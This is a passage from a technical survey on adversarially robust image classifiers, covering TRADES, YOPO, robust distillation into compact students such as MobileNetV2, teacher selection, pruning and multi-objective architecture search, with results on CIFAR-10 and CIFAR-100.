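In the model above, the two classes overlap because a normal distribution has no upper or lower limit. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real image classes do not overlap. They used the max norm to measure the distance from each CIFAR-10 training picture to the nearest one of a different class. The smallest distance was 0.212, or about 54 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and between test pictures and training pictures of another class it was 0.220. Both are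 far above 2ε = 0.062, the distance at which the cubes around two pictures would touch.

If possible pictures from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to any attack with a budget below r. It assigns each picture to the class that contains the nearest possible picture. An attacker who moves a picture by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so its classification doesn't change. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification.

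But the distances are weaker evidence than they appear. Pictures in a finite sample are usually far apart in the max norm, because they only need to differ a lot in one of 3,072 values. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, if a sample had 50,000 inputs with 3,072 weak features, every pair from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in some feature, while the attacker needs a change of only 0.07. The sample would pass the separation test, even though the trade-off provably exists. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements concern the datasets and do not imply perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution.

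They also trained a large network on data that included the CIFAR-10 test pictures, and it reached 100% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy. This shows that a network can represent a robust classifier for those pictures, but not that it could learn one without seeing them.

Human vision is better evidence that a robust classifier exists, since changes of 8/255 rarely affect what people see. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) accepts this but shows that a robust classifier can exist and still be impossible to learn from the training data. It constructs a family of tasks that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. In every task, one fragile feature always predicts the label, so ordinary learning is easy. But every learning algorithm averages below 51% robust accuracy across the family, because the robust rule cannot be inferred from the training data. This is a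 worst case, and robust classification may be much easier to learn on photographs.

Yang and colleagues' training results support part of their case. They adversarially trained a WRN-40-10, a wide ResNet with about 56 million weights, on CIFAR-10. The trained network resisted a 10-step PGD attack on about 93% of training images but only 43.5% of test images. It had enough capacity to fit the training set, but its robustness failed to generalize.

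Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, improved this somewhat. Combined with TRADES, a training loss explained below, it raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and clean accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7%. The same network reached 93.8% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so most of the drop in clean accuracy remained. Each result is from a single run.

### What remains when capacity is limited

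Even if the classes are fully separated, the argument gives no upper limit on how large a robust classifier must be. The classifier in the proof compares each input with every possible picture of every class. Storing just the CIFAR-10 training set for these comparisons would take 154 million numbers, while a compact network has at most a few million weights. A network can probably classify robustly with far fewer than 154 million weights, but nobody has shown that a few million are enough.

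The robust requirement is also harder to meet. Liu and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, the set of weights that classify every attacked training picture correctly can only shrink as ε grows. A large network may still have many such weights when a small one has none. The small network must then misclassify some pictures, and training determines whether the errors fall on clean or attacked ones.

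So the two kinds of network probably need different remedies. The WRN-40-10 fitted its attacked training images but generalized badly, which dropout can help with. The narrow network of Mądry and colleagues was already short of capacity, and dropout would reduce it further by switching off some of its units. Raising ε gradually, as Liu and colleagues did, suits that network better.

### TRADES

Since a compact network may have to give up some accuracy, it is useful to control how much. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed a training loss for this purpose, called TRADES. It starts from the fact that an attacker can end up with a wrong answer in two ways. Either the network already misclassifies the clean picture, or it classifies the clean picture correctly but gives a different answer somewhere within the budget.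 No picture can be in both groups, so their shares add up:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is 1 minus clean accuracy, and robust error is 1 minus robust accuracy. Boundary error is therefore clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. A network with 85% clean and 50% robust accuracy has a natural error of 15% and a boundary error of 35%.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which natural error and boundary error conflict. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the class alternates between successive intervals of width ε. The most accurate classifier changes its answer from each interval to the next and has no natural error. But an attacker can push any input into a neighbouring interval, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%, compared with 100%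 for the most accurate classifier.

Natural error and boundary error can't serve directly as training losses, because a count of mistakes does not change smoothly with the weights. The usual classification loss is a smooth substitute for natural error. In a two-class network whose answer is the sign of a single score f, the attacker changes the answer exactly when f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, which makes their product negative. A smooth loss on this product can therefore replace the boundary error. Zhang and colleagues proved that the two substitutes together give an upper bound on the robust error, and that no tighter bound of this kind holds for all data distributions.

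With more than two classes, the loss is

min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

where f(x) now stands for the network's class probabilities and L is cross-entropy. The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The second penalizes any difference between the answers to the clean and attacked pictures, and 1/λ, which many papers write as β, is its weight. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues has no such weight, since it only compares the answer to the attacked picture with the true label.

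For each batch, the training program does the following:

1. It adds a tiny amount of random noise to each picture. Without the noise there would be no difference between the two answers, and the gradient would be zero.
2. It takes PGD steps that increase the difference between the answers (ten steps on CIFAR-10).
3. It updates the weights using both terms of the loss.

The second term does not use the label, and a network can minimize it by giving every image the same output. Small networks sometimes collapse this way under PGD training, so putting a very high weight on this term is risky for them.

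### How the weight changes the result

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of the weight and attacked it with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031. The table shows six of those values, and its last column is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
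| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

As the weight rises, the network gains less robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses. The gain per point lost is about four points between weights of 0.1 and 1, two points between 1 and 2, and less than half a point between 3 and 5. In that last range the boundary error is still falling, but mostly because the network gets more clean pictures wrong.

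Zhang and colleagues also trained a WRN-34-10, which has about 46 million parameters, compared with about 11 million for a ResNet-18 of the usual width. Raising the weight on the robustness term from 1 to 6 reduced the WRN-34-10's clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and increased its robust accuracy from 49.1% to 56.6%, a gain of two points for each point of clean accuracy lost. The ResNet-18 gained only 1.1 points for each point lost when the weight rose from 1 to 5. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that smaller networks lose more clean accuracy for the same gain in robustness, although both networks are above the compact range.

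The results on handwritten digits are less consistent. Yang and colleagues compared a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers to a larger one with four and three, both at ε = 0.1:

| Network | TRADES weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 1 | 99.3% | 96.6% |
| Smaller | 6 | 97.5% | 93.7% |
| Larger | 1 | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| Larger | 6 | 99.6% | 98.7% |

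With the higher weight, the smaller network got worse on both measures. Its clean accuracy on the training pictures was only 97.5%, which suggests that it was underfitting. But Zhang and colleagues had earlier raised the weight from 1 to 5 in a network with the same numbers of layers, at the same ε, and its clean accuracy fell by only about 0.1 points while its robust accuracy rose by 0.9. The decline that Yang and colleagues saw may therefore depend on their training settings as much as on the size of the network.

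A weight that suits a large network may still be too high for a small one. Anyone comparing architectures under TRADES, as in TAM-NAS (an architecture search covered later), has to choose a weight first, and the ranking may depend on it.

### The computing cost and YOPO

PGD also makes adversarial training slow because it computes gradients repeatedly. In *You Only Propagate Once*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) report that ordinary training of a 34-layer wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 took 233 minutes. Training with 10-step PGD took 2,713 minutes, almost twelve times as long.

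Using fewer PGD steps in training weakens the defence. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, a network trained with 40 steps kept 96.6% accuracy under a 40-step attack, while one trained with 10 steps kept only 77.0%.

Their method, YOPO, takes most of its steps in the first layer alone. The perturbation δ enters the network there and affects later layers only through that layer's output. If f₀ is the first layer, the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

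∇_δ L = p · ∇_δ f₀(x + δ)

Here p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Computing p requires a pass through the whole network, while the other factor requires only the first layer. PGD recomputes both at every step. YOPO-m-n computes p once, keeps it fixed for n steps, and repeats this m times. YOPO-5-3, for example, updates the perturbation 15 times with five full passes. It also adds up the weight gradients from all five passes, whereas PGD training uses only the final perturbed image to update the weights.

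The fixed p becomes less accurate as the perturbation moves, so YOPO follows an approximate gradient. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) analyses it as a pair of nested gradient methods with inexact gradients and proves convergence under certain assumptions. In practice the approximation worked well on the wide ResNet, which the group tested with 20-step PGD:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
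|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 5 steps | 89.7% | 43.9% | 1,574 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 87.3% | 47.0% | 2,713 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.3% | 43.0% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.7% | 48.0% | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 was 5.7 times faster than 10-step PGD, with slightly lower clean accuracy and slightly higher robust accuracy. Its steps take less computation, but that explains only part of the speedup. YOPO-5-3 and 5-step PGD need about the same computation per epoch, yet YOPO-5-3 finished in less than a third of the time, so it must have needed far fewer epochs. The extra weight gradients are probably the reason.

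YOPO also works with TRADES. On a ResNet-18, it reduced training time from 633 to 259 minutes, while clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 87.8% and robust accuracy from 44.5% to 46.1%. A more aggressive version took 218 minutes, but its robust accuracy was two points lower than with ordinary TRADES. These networks are all larger than the compact range, and the tests predate AutoAttack. If the savings carry over to compact networks, they would be most useful in architecture search, which may require training many candidates.

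### Extra and generated data

The large gap between training and test robustness suggests that more training images should help. With very few, adversarial training can even reduce robustness. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) trained networks on small subsets of CIFAR-10 and attacked them by covering a 2×2 square of pixels. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training when the subset was small, and a lower one when it was large. The result concerns attacks that remove information about the object, such as masks and motion blur, so it may not apply to small changes spread over all pixels.

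More data does not necessarily close the gap in clean accuracy, though. When Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set, adversarial training improved clean accuracy on small sets, most clearly for handwritten digits. On larger sets, the adversarially trained networks had lower clean accuracy than those with ordinary training.

Since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, researchers now generate more with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures that resemble the training set. Large networks improve substantially with this extra data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 93.1% clean accuracy and 71.6% under AutoAttack for a network with 79 million parameters, trained on seven generated pictures for every real one. Another network, trained entirely on generated pictures, did slightly better,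 with 93.3% and 71.7%. By comparison, the WRN-34-10 with TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% under PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Clean accuracy is now within a few points of what ordinary training achieves, so much of the loss in clean accuracy in large networks was avoidable.

The 79-million-parameter network also beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters, by one point under AutoAttack. Size still matters, but the older network was too large for its compute budget according to the 2024 study's scaling laws, which predict the best combination of network size and data for a given amount of computation. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarizes the CIFAR-10 evidence as showing that robustness grows with both model and dataset size and levels off near 90%, partly because at that level some of the attacked pictures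 also fool people. The quality of the generated pictures also affects robustness.

There is much less evidence for compact networks. Current experiments still mostly use large models. For example, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses TRADES with 1, 20 or 50 million generated images, but its smallest CIFAR-10 network, a WRN-28-10, has about 36 million weights. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) compared published training configurations and found that model size affects AutoAttack accuracy more when the training includes generated data, which suggests that small networks benefit less from that data.

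A plausible reason is that generated pictures help a network that fits its training set but generalizes badly, whereas a network too small to fit even the original 50,000 pictures under attack would gain no capacity from a million more. Networks with a few million weights may be in between and might gain something from extra pictures. The smallest ones may gain more from better training targets, such as the class probabilities of a large robust network.

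## Deriving a small robust network from a large one

Large networks reach much higher robust accuracy than small ones, and a designer can use a large network to produce a small one in two ways. Robustness distillation trains a separate small network, the student, to match the outputs of a large robust network, the teacher. Pruning deletes most of the large network's weights.

Distillation raises the AutoAttack accuracy of a network small enough for a phone by about four points on CIFAR-10 compared with TRADES, and its clean accuracy by about two. Most of that gain dates from 2021, and newer loss functions have added less than a point. The choice of teacher matters much more, and some of the most robust networks available make the student less robust than it would be without a teacher.

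### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

In ordinary training, the target for a picture of a cat is 100% cat and 0% everything else. In distillation, the target is the teacher's own class probabilities, or soft label, for example 70% cat, 25% dog and 5% truck. The usual measure of how far the student's probabilities q are from the target p is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree:

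KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ · log(pₖ / qₖ), summed over the classes k

The gradient of this loss with respect to the student's score for a class is the student's probability minus the target probability. Suppose the student gives an attacked picture of a cat a 40% probability of being a cat. The size of the correction then depends on the target:

| Target for the attacked picture | Target probability of cat | Gap to the student's 40% |
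|---|---|---|
| True label | 100% | 60 points |
| Teacher's answer to the clean picture | 70% | 30 points |
| Teacher's answer to the attacked picture | 50% | 10 points |

A compact network often cannot get close to 100% on attacked pictures. The narrow ResNet of Mądry and colleagues finished training at about 33%. Soft labels are easier to match and produce smaller corrections on ambiguous pictures, but they lose this advantage if the teacher's confidence is always nearly 100%.

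### The losses of RSLAD, ARD and AdaAD

Bojia Zi and colleagues introduced RSLAD (robust soft label adversarial distillation) in 2021. Write T(x) and S(x) for the class probabilities of the teacher and the student. The teacher is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change. The inner step finds a perturbed picture x′ on which the student differs as much as possible from the teacher's answer to the clean picture:

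x′ = arg max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( T(x) ‖ S(x′) )

The outer step adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce the difference on both the clean and the perturbed picture:

min over θ of (1 − α) · KL( T(x) ‖ S(x) ) + α · KL( T(x) ‖ S(x′) )

where α sets the balance between the two. For each batch, the training program does the following:

1. It runs the teacher once on the clean pictures and stores the probabilities.
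2. It takes PGD steps, usually ten, that increase the inner loss. These need gradients from the student only.
3. It updates the student's weights using both terms of the outer loss.

RSLAD is close to TRADES, but it compares the student's output on the attacked image with the teacher's output on the clean image, where TRADES uses the student's own. A student can minimize the second term of TRADES by giving every image the same output. This doesn't minimize RSLAD's loss, because the teacher's outputs differ from image to image.

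Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, set RSLAD beside two other methods, ARD (2020) and AdaAD (2023). Leaving out the terms for clean pictures, the differences are:

| Method | The attack maximizes | The student's target on x′ |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | Cross-entropy between the true label and S(x′) | T(x) |
| RSLAD | KL( T(x) ‖ S(x′) ) | T(x) |
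| AdaAD | KL( T(x′) ‖ S(x′) ) | T(x′) |

ARD, the earliest of the three, attacks the student in the ordinary way and uses the teacher only when updating the weights. AdaAD also gives the teacher the perturbed image. If the perturbation has made the image ambiguous, the teacher's output can reflect the ambiguity, as in the last row of the cat example. But if the perturbation causes the teacher to misclassify the image, the teacher passes that error on to the student. AdaAD also takes more computation, because every attack step needs a gradient through the teacher.

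The comparisons below also include IGDM, which adds a term to AdaAD. The term matches how the two networks' outputs change between x + δ and x − δ, which indirectly matches their gradients.

### Results for MobileNetV2

MobileNetV2 is the usual compact student. With ten output classes, it has a little over two million weights. Three recent methods change the examples or the teacher and are intended to improve what the student learns.

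CGARD, from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, searches for two perturbed pictures at once within the same budget. The student sees x′ and the teacher sees x″. The search maximizes the difference between S(x′) and T(x″), but x″ must not raise the teacher's cross-entropy loss above its value on the clean picture. If a step breaks this rule, the program resets x″ to the clean picture. The student's loss is then

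0.3 · KL( T(x″) ‖ S(x′) ) + 0.7 · KL( T(x′) ‖ S(x′) )

so the student learns from one teacher answer that is at least as confident in the true class as usual, and from another that takes the attack into account. With a ResNet-18 student, either term alone gave about 51.8% under AutoAttack, and the two together gave 52.5%.

*CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also changes the teacher, using a three-stage method. It first distils a student with an existing method such as AdaAD. Next it freezes the student and trains the teacher for 20 epochs to match the student's answers, partly on inputs where the two disagree most. For clean pictures, it uses the student's answer to a copy perturbed to lower the student's loss, to make the student's guidance more reliable. Finally, it trains the same student for another 30 epochs under the modified teacher. Li and colleagues describe CIARD (2025) as using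 one clean and one robust teacher, and updating the robust one while the student trains.

The two 2026 papers come from the same group and share most of their baseline results, so one table can combine them. Every student is a MobileNetV2, and the teacher for each dataset is a WRN-34-10. CIFAR-100 has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but 100 classes. All figures are percentages at ε = 8/255, and PGD uses 20 steps.

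| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | PGD | AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 84.75 | 57.83 | 54.33 | 59.40 | 33.71 | 29.19 |
| PGD training, no teacher | 79.99 | 49.23 | 45.11 | 56.00 | 27.73 | 23.25 |
| TRADES, no teacher | 80.98 | 49.97 | 46.51 | 56.82 | 28.22 | 23.18 |
| ARD | 81.80 | 52.50 | 48.67 | 57.25 | 31.00 | 26.02 |
| RSLAD | 83.11 | 54.24 | 50.28 | 56.78 | 32.11 | 26.94 |
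| AdaAD | 83.86 | 54.06 | 49.95 | 57.95 | 30.92 | 25.55 |
| AdaAD + IGDM | 81.48 | 54.72 | 50.34 | 57.12 | 32.33 | 27.44 |
| CARD on AdaAD | 83.90 | 53.71 | 50.02 | 58.24 | 31.30 | 26.40 |
| CARD on AdaAD + IGDM | 81.73 | 54.54 | 50.37 | 57.14 | 32.59 | 27.74 |
| CGARD | 82.19 | 54.96 | 50.86 | 56.79 | 32.95 | 27.66 |

Having a teacher helps. RSLAD improved on TRADES by 3.8 points under AutoAttack on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 it also raised clean accuracy by 2.1 points, though the student's clean accuracy was still far below the 91.8% of a MobileNetV2 with ordinary training.

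The gains since RSLAD are much smaller. CGARD beats RSLAD by 0.58 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy is 0.92 points lower. On CIFAR-100 it leads by 0.72 points, the largest gain that Li and colleagues claim for it. Their comparison leaves out AdaAD + IGDM, which appears in the CARD paper with the same teacher. CGARD leads that method by only 0.22 points on CIFAR-100, and CARD applied to AdaAD + IGDM does slightly better than CGARD.

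CARD raised MobileNetV2's AutoAttack accuracy by 0.03 to 0.85 points over the method it started from. The gain over AdaAD on CIFAR-10 was 0.79 points with a WRN-28-10 teacher but only 0.07 with the WRN-34-10. Part of the improvement comes from the 30 extra epochs of training. In the CIFAR-100 case with the 0.85-point gain, continuing to train the student with the unchanged teacher gave 0.60 points. Refining the teacher therefore added only 0.25 points of AutoAttack accuracy, although it also raised clean accuracy by 1.15 points over extra training alone.

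Both papers give single figures without a spread between runs. With 10,000 test pictures, the standard error of each robust accuracy is about half a point from sampling alone, though it is smaller for the difference between two networks on the same pictures. The order of the last few methods in the table could easily change in a repeat. CGARD also trains each student for 300 epochs with ten attack steps per batch, so repeats take a lot of computation. (ProARD, which distils into many students at once, spreads this cost.)

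On CIFAR-100, the best student's accuracy under AutoAttack is within 1.5 points of its teacher's. A better loss can therefore add little unless the student can become more robust than the teacher, so using a more robust teacher seems the obvious next step.

### Why a stronger teacher can give a weaker student

The WRN-34-10 in the table is a modest teacher by current standards. Lee and Chung took 15 teachers from the RobustBench leaderboard and distilled each into a ResNet-18 using each of six methods. The table shows seven of these teachers, labelled by architecture and lead author. The fourth column gives the average AutoAttack accuracy of each teacher's six students, and the last column is explained below.

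| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Students' average | Transferable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 (Bartoldson) | 366 million | 73.7% | 43.2% | 20% |
| WRN-70-16 (Wang) | 267 million | 70.7% | 46.4% | 37% |
| WRN-70-16 (Rebuffi) | 267 million | 64.2% | 50.2% | 68% |
| WRN-28-10 (Gowal) | 36 million | 63.4% | 42.1% | 15% |
| WRN-28-10 (Carmon) | 36 million | 59.5% | 48.5% | 65% |
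| WRN-34-10 (Chen) | 46 million | 56.9% | 51.9% | 98% |
| ResNet-18 (Sehwag) | 11 million | 55.5% | 45.4% | 37% |

Training the same student with TRADES and no teacher gave 46.5%. The second-weakest teacher produced the best students, while students of the most robust teacher, from the 2024 scaling-law study, scored more than three points below the TRADES result.

MobileNetV2 students also did worse when distilled from the most robust teacher than when trained with TRADES. RSLAD gave 42.6% and AdaAD + IGDM 43.6%, while TRADES gave 46.5%. These are averages over three runs, and the differences are far larger than those between the methods in the previous section.

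The size of the teacher does not predict the results, although the RSLAD paper attributed a milder version of this problem to the gap in capacity. On that account, a student cannot imitate the functions that a much larger teacher computes. But the two WRN-70-16 teachers have the same architecture, and their students differ by almost four points. The students of the two WRN-28-10 teachers differ by more than six. The ResNet-18 teacher has the same architecture as its students, so there is no capacity gap, and they still did worse than when trained with TRADES.

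### The transferability account

Lee and Chung explain the difference by whether attacks on the student also affect the teacher. Let δ_S be the worst perturbation for the student and δ_T the worst for the teacher. They call a picture transferable if

KL( T(x + δ_S) ‖ T(x) ) ≥ KL( T(x + δ_S) ‖ T(x + δ_T) )

A training picture is transferable if the teacher's output under the student's attack is closer to its output under its own worst attack than to its output on the clean picture. For the Chen teacher, 98% of the training pictures are transferable, compared with 20% for the most robust teacher. Across the 15 teachers, this share tracks the students' results fairly well, with some exceptions.

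When the attack fails to move the teacher, its soft label on the attacked picture stays close to 100% for one class. Lee and Chung measure this with the entropy of the label,

H(p) = −Σ pₖ · log pₖ

which is 0 for complete certainty and log 10 ≈ 2.30 for ten equally likely classes. A low-entropy label is nearly the same as the true label in ordinary adversarial training, so the teacher no longer softens the target.

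The student then overfits. Its accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but peaks and then falls on the test images. Students trained with RSLAD lost 0.15 points of this test accuracy between their best and last epochs under the Chen teacher, 5.4 points under the most robust teacher and 7.0 points under the Gowal teacher. Students trained on different halves of the data also disagreed more when their teacher was confident. To check that confidence was responsible, Lee and Chung mixed increasing amounts of the true label into the Rebuffi teacher's soft labels. Disagreement and overfitting both rose steadily.

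The proposed remedy, SAAD, multiplies each picture's loss by the entropy of the teacher's prediction for the attacked version. If the teacher gives three classes probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, the entropy is 0.86. For probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, it is 0.11, so the first picture's loss gets almost eight times as much weight. A variant, SAAD-C, also trains the student on the clean pictures, giving most weight to those where the teacher is confident.

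With the most robust teacher, SAAD raised MobileNetV2 to 49.9% AutoAttack accuracy and 82.0% clean accuracy, while SAAD-C reached 49.3% and 85.2%. The implementation also averages the student's weights during training, which is known to reduce this kind of overfitting, so the entropy weighting may not account for the whole gain.

SAAD makes a very strong teacher usable, but that teacher is still not the best choice for robustness. A ResNet-18 student trained with SAAD reached 50.3% under the most robust teacher and 52.7% under a larger version of the Chen teacher, which itself has only 57.7% AutoAttack accuracy. Plain AdaAD + IGDM reached 52.6% under the same larger Chen teacher.

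### Pictures that the student cannot learn

The transferability account leaves open why the student should overfit on just those pictures where the teacher is confident. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to particular training pictures. They trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six methods with ten random starts each, and took every network at its most robust epoch. They then counted the training pictures that all 60 got wrong under a PGD attack:

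| Architecture | Pictures that every network got wrong, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 |

They call these pictures robustly unlearnable for that architecture. Such pictures make up 18% of the training set for MobileNetV2 but only 3% for the WRN-34-10. A large teacher can therefore robustly learn many of the pictures that no MobileNetV2 can, and it can be confident about them for reasons that the student cannot reproduce.

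A simplified model shows what this confidence does. Each input belongs to one of two classes and consists of several patches. One patch contains the signal that identifies the class, and the others contain random noise. In most inputs the signal points in a direction u, but in a few it points in a direction v that the student cannot detect. The student's output is a single score f, positive for the correct class, and its probability for that class is σ(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). If the teacher's probability for the correct class is t, the gradient of the loss with respect to f is

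σ(f) − t

The student detects no signal in an input of the second kind, so f starts near 0 and σ(f) near 0.5. If the teacher can detect v, it gives t close to 1, and the gradient stays near −0.5 unless the student memorizes the noise in that particular input. If the teacher cannot detect v either, it gives t = 0.5, so the gradient is about zero and the student does not memorize the noise.

Lee and Chung prove that in this model the student learns u under both teachers. But once the student has trained long enough with the confident teacher, an attacker can use the memorized noise to overpower u on new inputs, and robust error is at least about 50%. With the uncertain teacher, robust error goes to zero. The proof assumes that the student cannot detect v at all, which is stricter than anything known about real networks.

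Experiments on CIFAR-10 support the main idea. In one, Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of a ResNet-18's unlearnable pictures and adversarially trained it without a teacher. The network fitted almost all of the shuffled labels, and its robust accuracy on test pictures followed nearly the same course as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable pictures seriously reduced robust accuracy. So what the network learns from the unlearnable pictures doesn't seem to help it on new ones.

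Another test varied the perturbation budget. At ε = 2/255, only 38 images were unlearnable for a ResNet-18, and the accuracies of students trained by four teachers were within two points of each other. At 8/255, 5,217 images were unlearnable, and the students' accuracy ranged from 41.9% to 55.5%.

### Choosing a teacher

Both papers hold that an overconfident teacher makes the student overfit, but they disagree about why. The 2025 paper attributes the overfitting to attacks transferring poorly between the two networks. The 2026 paper treats poor transfer as a symptom and attributes the overfitting to images the student cannot learn. This makes the student's capacity part of the explanation again, because a smaller student has more such images. The teacher's size matters only indirectly, through how confident the teacher is about those images.

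The results with shuffled labels support the 2026 account because they show overfitting on the unlearnable images even without a teacher. The teacher comparisons distinguish the two accounts less well, since both papers measure nearly the same thing, the entropy of the teacher's predictions on adversarial images made to fool the student. The 2026 account also suggests that a confident teacher should harm MobileNetV2 more than ResNet-18. In the 2025 experiments with RSLAD, MobileNetV2 lost more than ResNet-18 relative to TRADES under one confident teacher, but less under the other.

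The 2026 paper offers designers a test for choosing a teacher before any distillation. Lee and Chung adversarially train one reference network, collect the training images it misclassifies under attack, and calculate the average entropy of each candidate teacher's predictions on them. Across 19 public teachers, this entropy correlated above 0.9 with the resulting student's robust accuracy. The teacher's own robust accuracy did not help in choosing. All 19 teachers were more robust than the student could become by itself. This condition is necessary because a useless network that gives every class a 10% probability would have the highest entropy.

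The choice of teacher has a large effect compared with the choice of loss. Lee and Chung distilled a low-entropy teacher (0.06) and a high-entropy one (1.88) with the same five methods. The students averaged 40.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with the low-entropy teacher and 50.6% with the high-entropy one. With the teacher fixed, changing the method moved accuracy by four to six points.

Stopping training early recovers some of the lost robustness. Under 20-step PGD, the low-entropy teacher's students were 12.5 points behind the others at the end of training, but about 5.8 points behind at their best epochs. Late overfitting therefore explains roughly half of the gap, and the low-entropy teacher was worse even before its students began to overfit.

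Most of these experiments used ResNet-18, which has about five times as many weights as MobileNetV2. Memorizing noise requires spare capacity, and a network with a few hundred thousand weights may have none. A confident teacher would probably still harm such a network, because the network could not match the teacher's targets, and early stopping would not fix that.

### Pruning a robust network

The simplest way to prune a large network is to remove the weights closest to zero and then train the remaining ones further. A WRN-34-10 has 46 million weights, so reducing it to two million means removing about 96% of them.

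Shaokai Ye and colleagues tested this under attack in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (2019). They combined pruning with adversarial training, so the network adapted to losing weights while it learned to resist attacks. In ordinary training, a small network trained from scratch can often match a pruned one of the same size. They found that under adversarial training it could not match the pruned network on both clean and robust accuracy, even when it started from weights inherited from the large network. This fits Liu and colleagues' argument that good weights can exist for a small network but be hard to find through training.

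HYDRA, which Vikash Sehwag and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the adversarial training loss to choose which weights to keep, rather than assuming that the smallest weights matter little for robustness. It gives every weight an importance score, keeps only the weights with the highest scores, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent on that loss. It then fixes the selection and trains the remaining weights. GRAPE (2026) works in the opposite direction, releasing parameters gradually during training.

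A pruned network with two million weights is not equivalent to a MobileNetV2 with two million. If the removed weights are scattered through the layers, the device has to store the position of each remaining weight as well as its value. Ordinary processors also gain little speed from scattered zeros. The pruned WRN-34-10 still has all of its layers and channels, so it needs as much working memory for intermediate results as before. Removing whole channels avoids these problems, but it gives the pruning method less freedom and usually lowers accuracy more. (Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, can shrink either kind of network further.)

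Pruning also keeps the basic design of the large network, whereas distillation works with any student architecture. The difference in robustness between architectures can be as large as the gain from a teacher. With the same teacher and method, a ResNet-18 student was about two points more robust than MobileNetV2, but it had five times as many weights. Architecture search could test whether another network of MobileNetV2's size can close that gap.

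## Searching architectures for accuracy, robustness and size at once

Most architecture searches for robust networks optimize only clean and robust accuracy and leave size to the designer. The most convincing gain so far comes from ARNAS. Its network is about four percentage points more accurate under AutoAttack than one from a search that did not optimize for robustness, but it also needs more than twice as much arithmetic per image.

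### Ranking candidates with NSGA-II

NSGA-II is an evolutionary algorithm that Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002. It keeps a population of candidates and tries to improve it over many generations. *RAM-NAS* (2025) uses it to trade accuracy against latency in robot vision. *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks* (Liu and Jin, 2021) uses it to trade clean accuracy against robustness.

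The algorithm ranks candidates by Pareto dominance, so nobody has to decide in advance how much robustness is worth a point of clean accuracy. Take five invented networks:

| Network | Clean error | Robust error | Million parameters | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 65% | 2.2 | 1 |
| B | 24% | 68% | 1.7 | 1 |
| C | 19% | 69% | 2.0 | 1 |
| D | 25% | 70% | 1.9 | 2 |
| E | 22% | 66% | 2.3 | 2 |

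C has the lowest clean error, A the lowest robust error and B the fewest parameters, so none of these three dominates another. B beats D and A beats E on every measure, so A, B and C form the first front. NSGA-II sets them aside and repeats the test on the rest, which puts D and E in the second front. E ranks below B despite having lower clean and robust error, because A dominates E.

Within a front, NSGA-II prefers candidates that differ from the others. It measures this by crowding distance:

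distance = sum over objectives of (f_next − f_previous) / (f_max − f_min)

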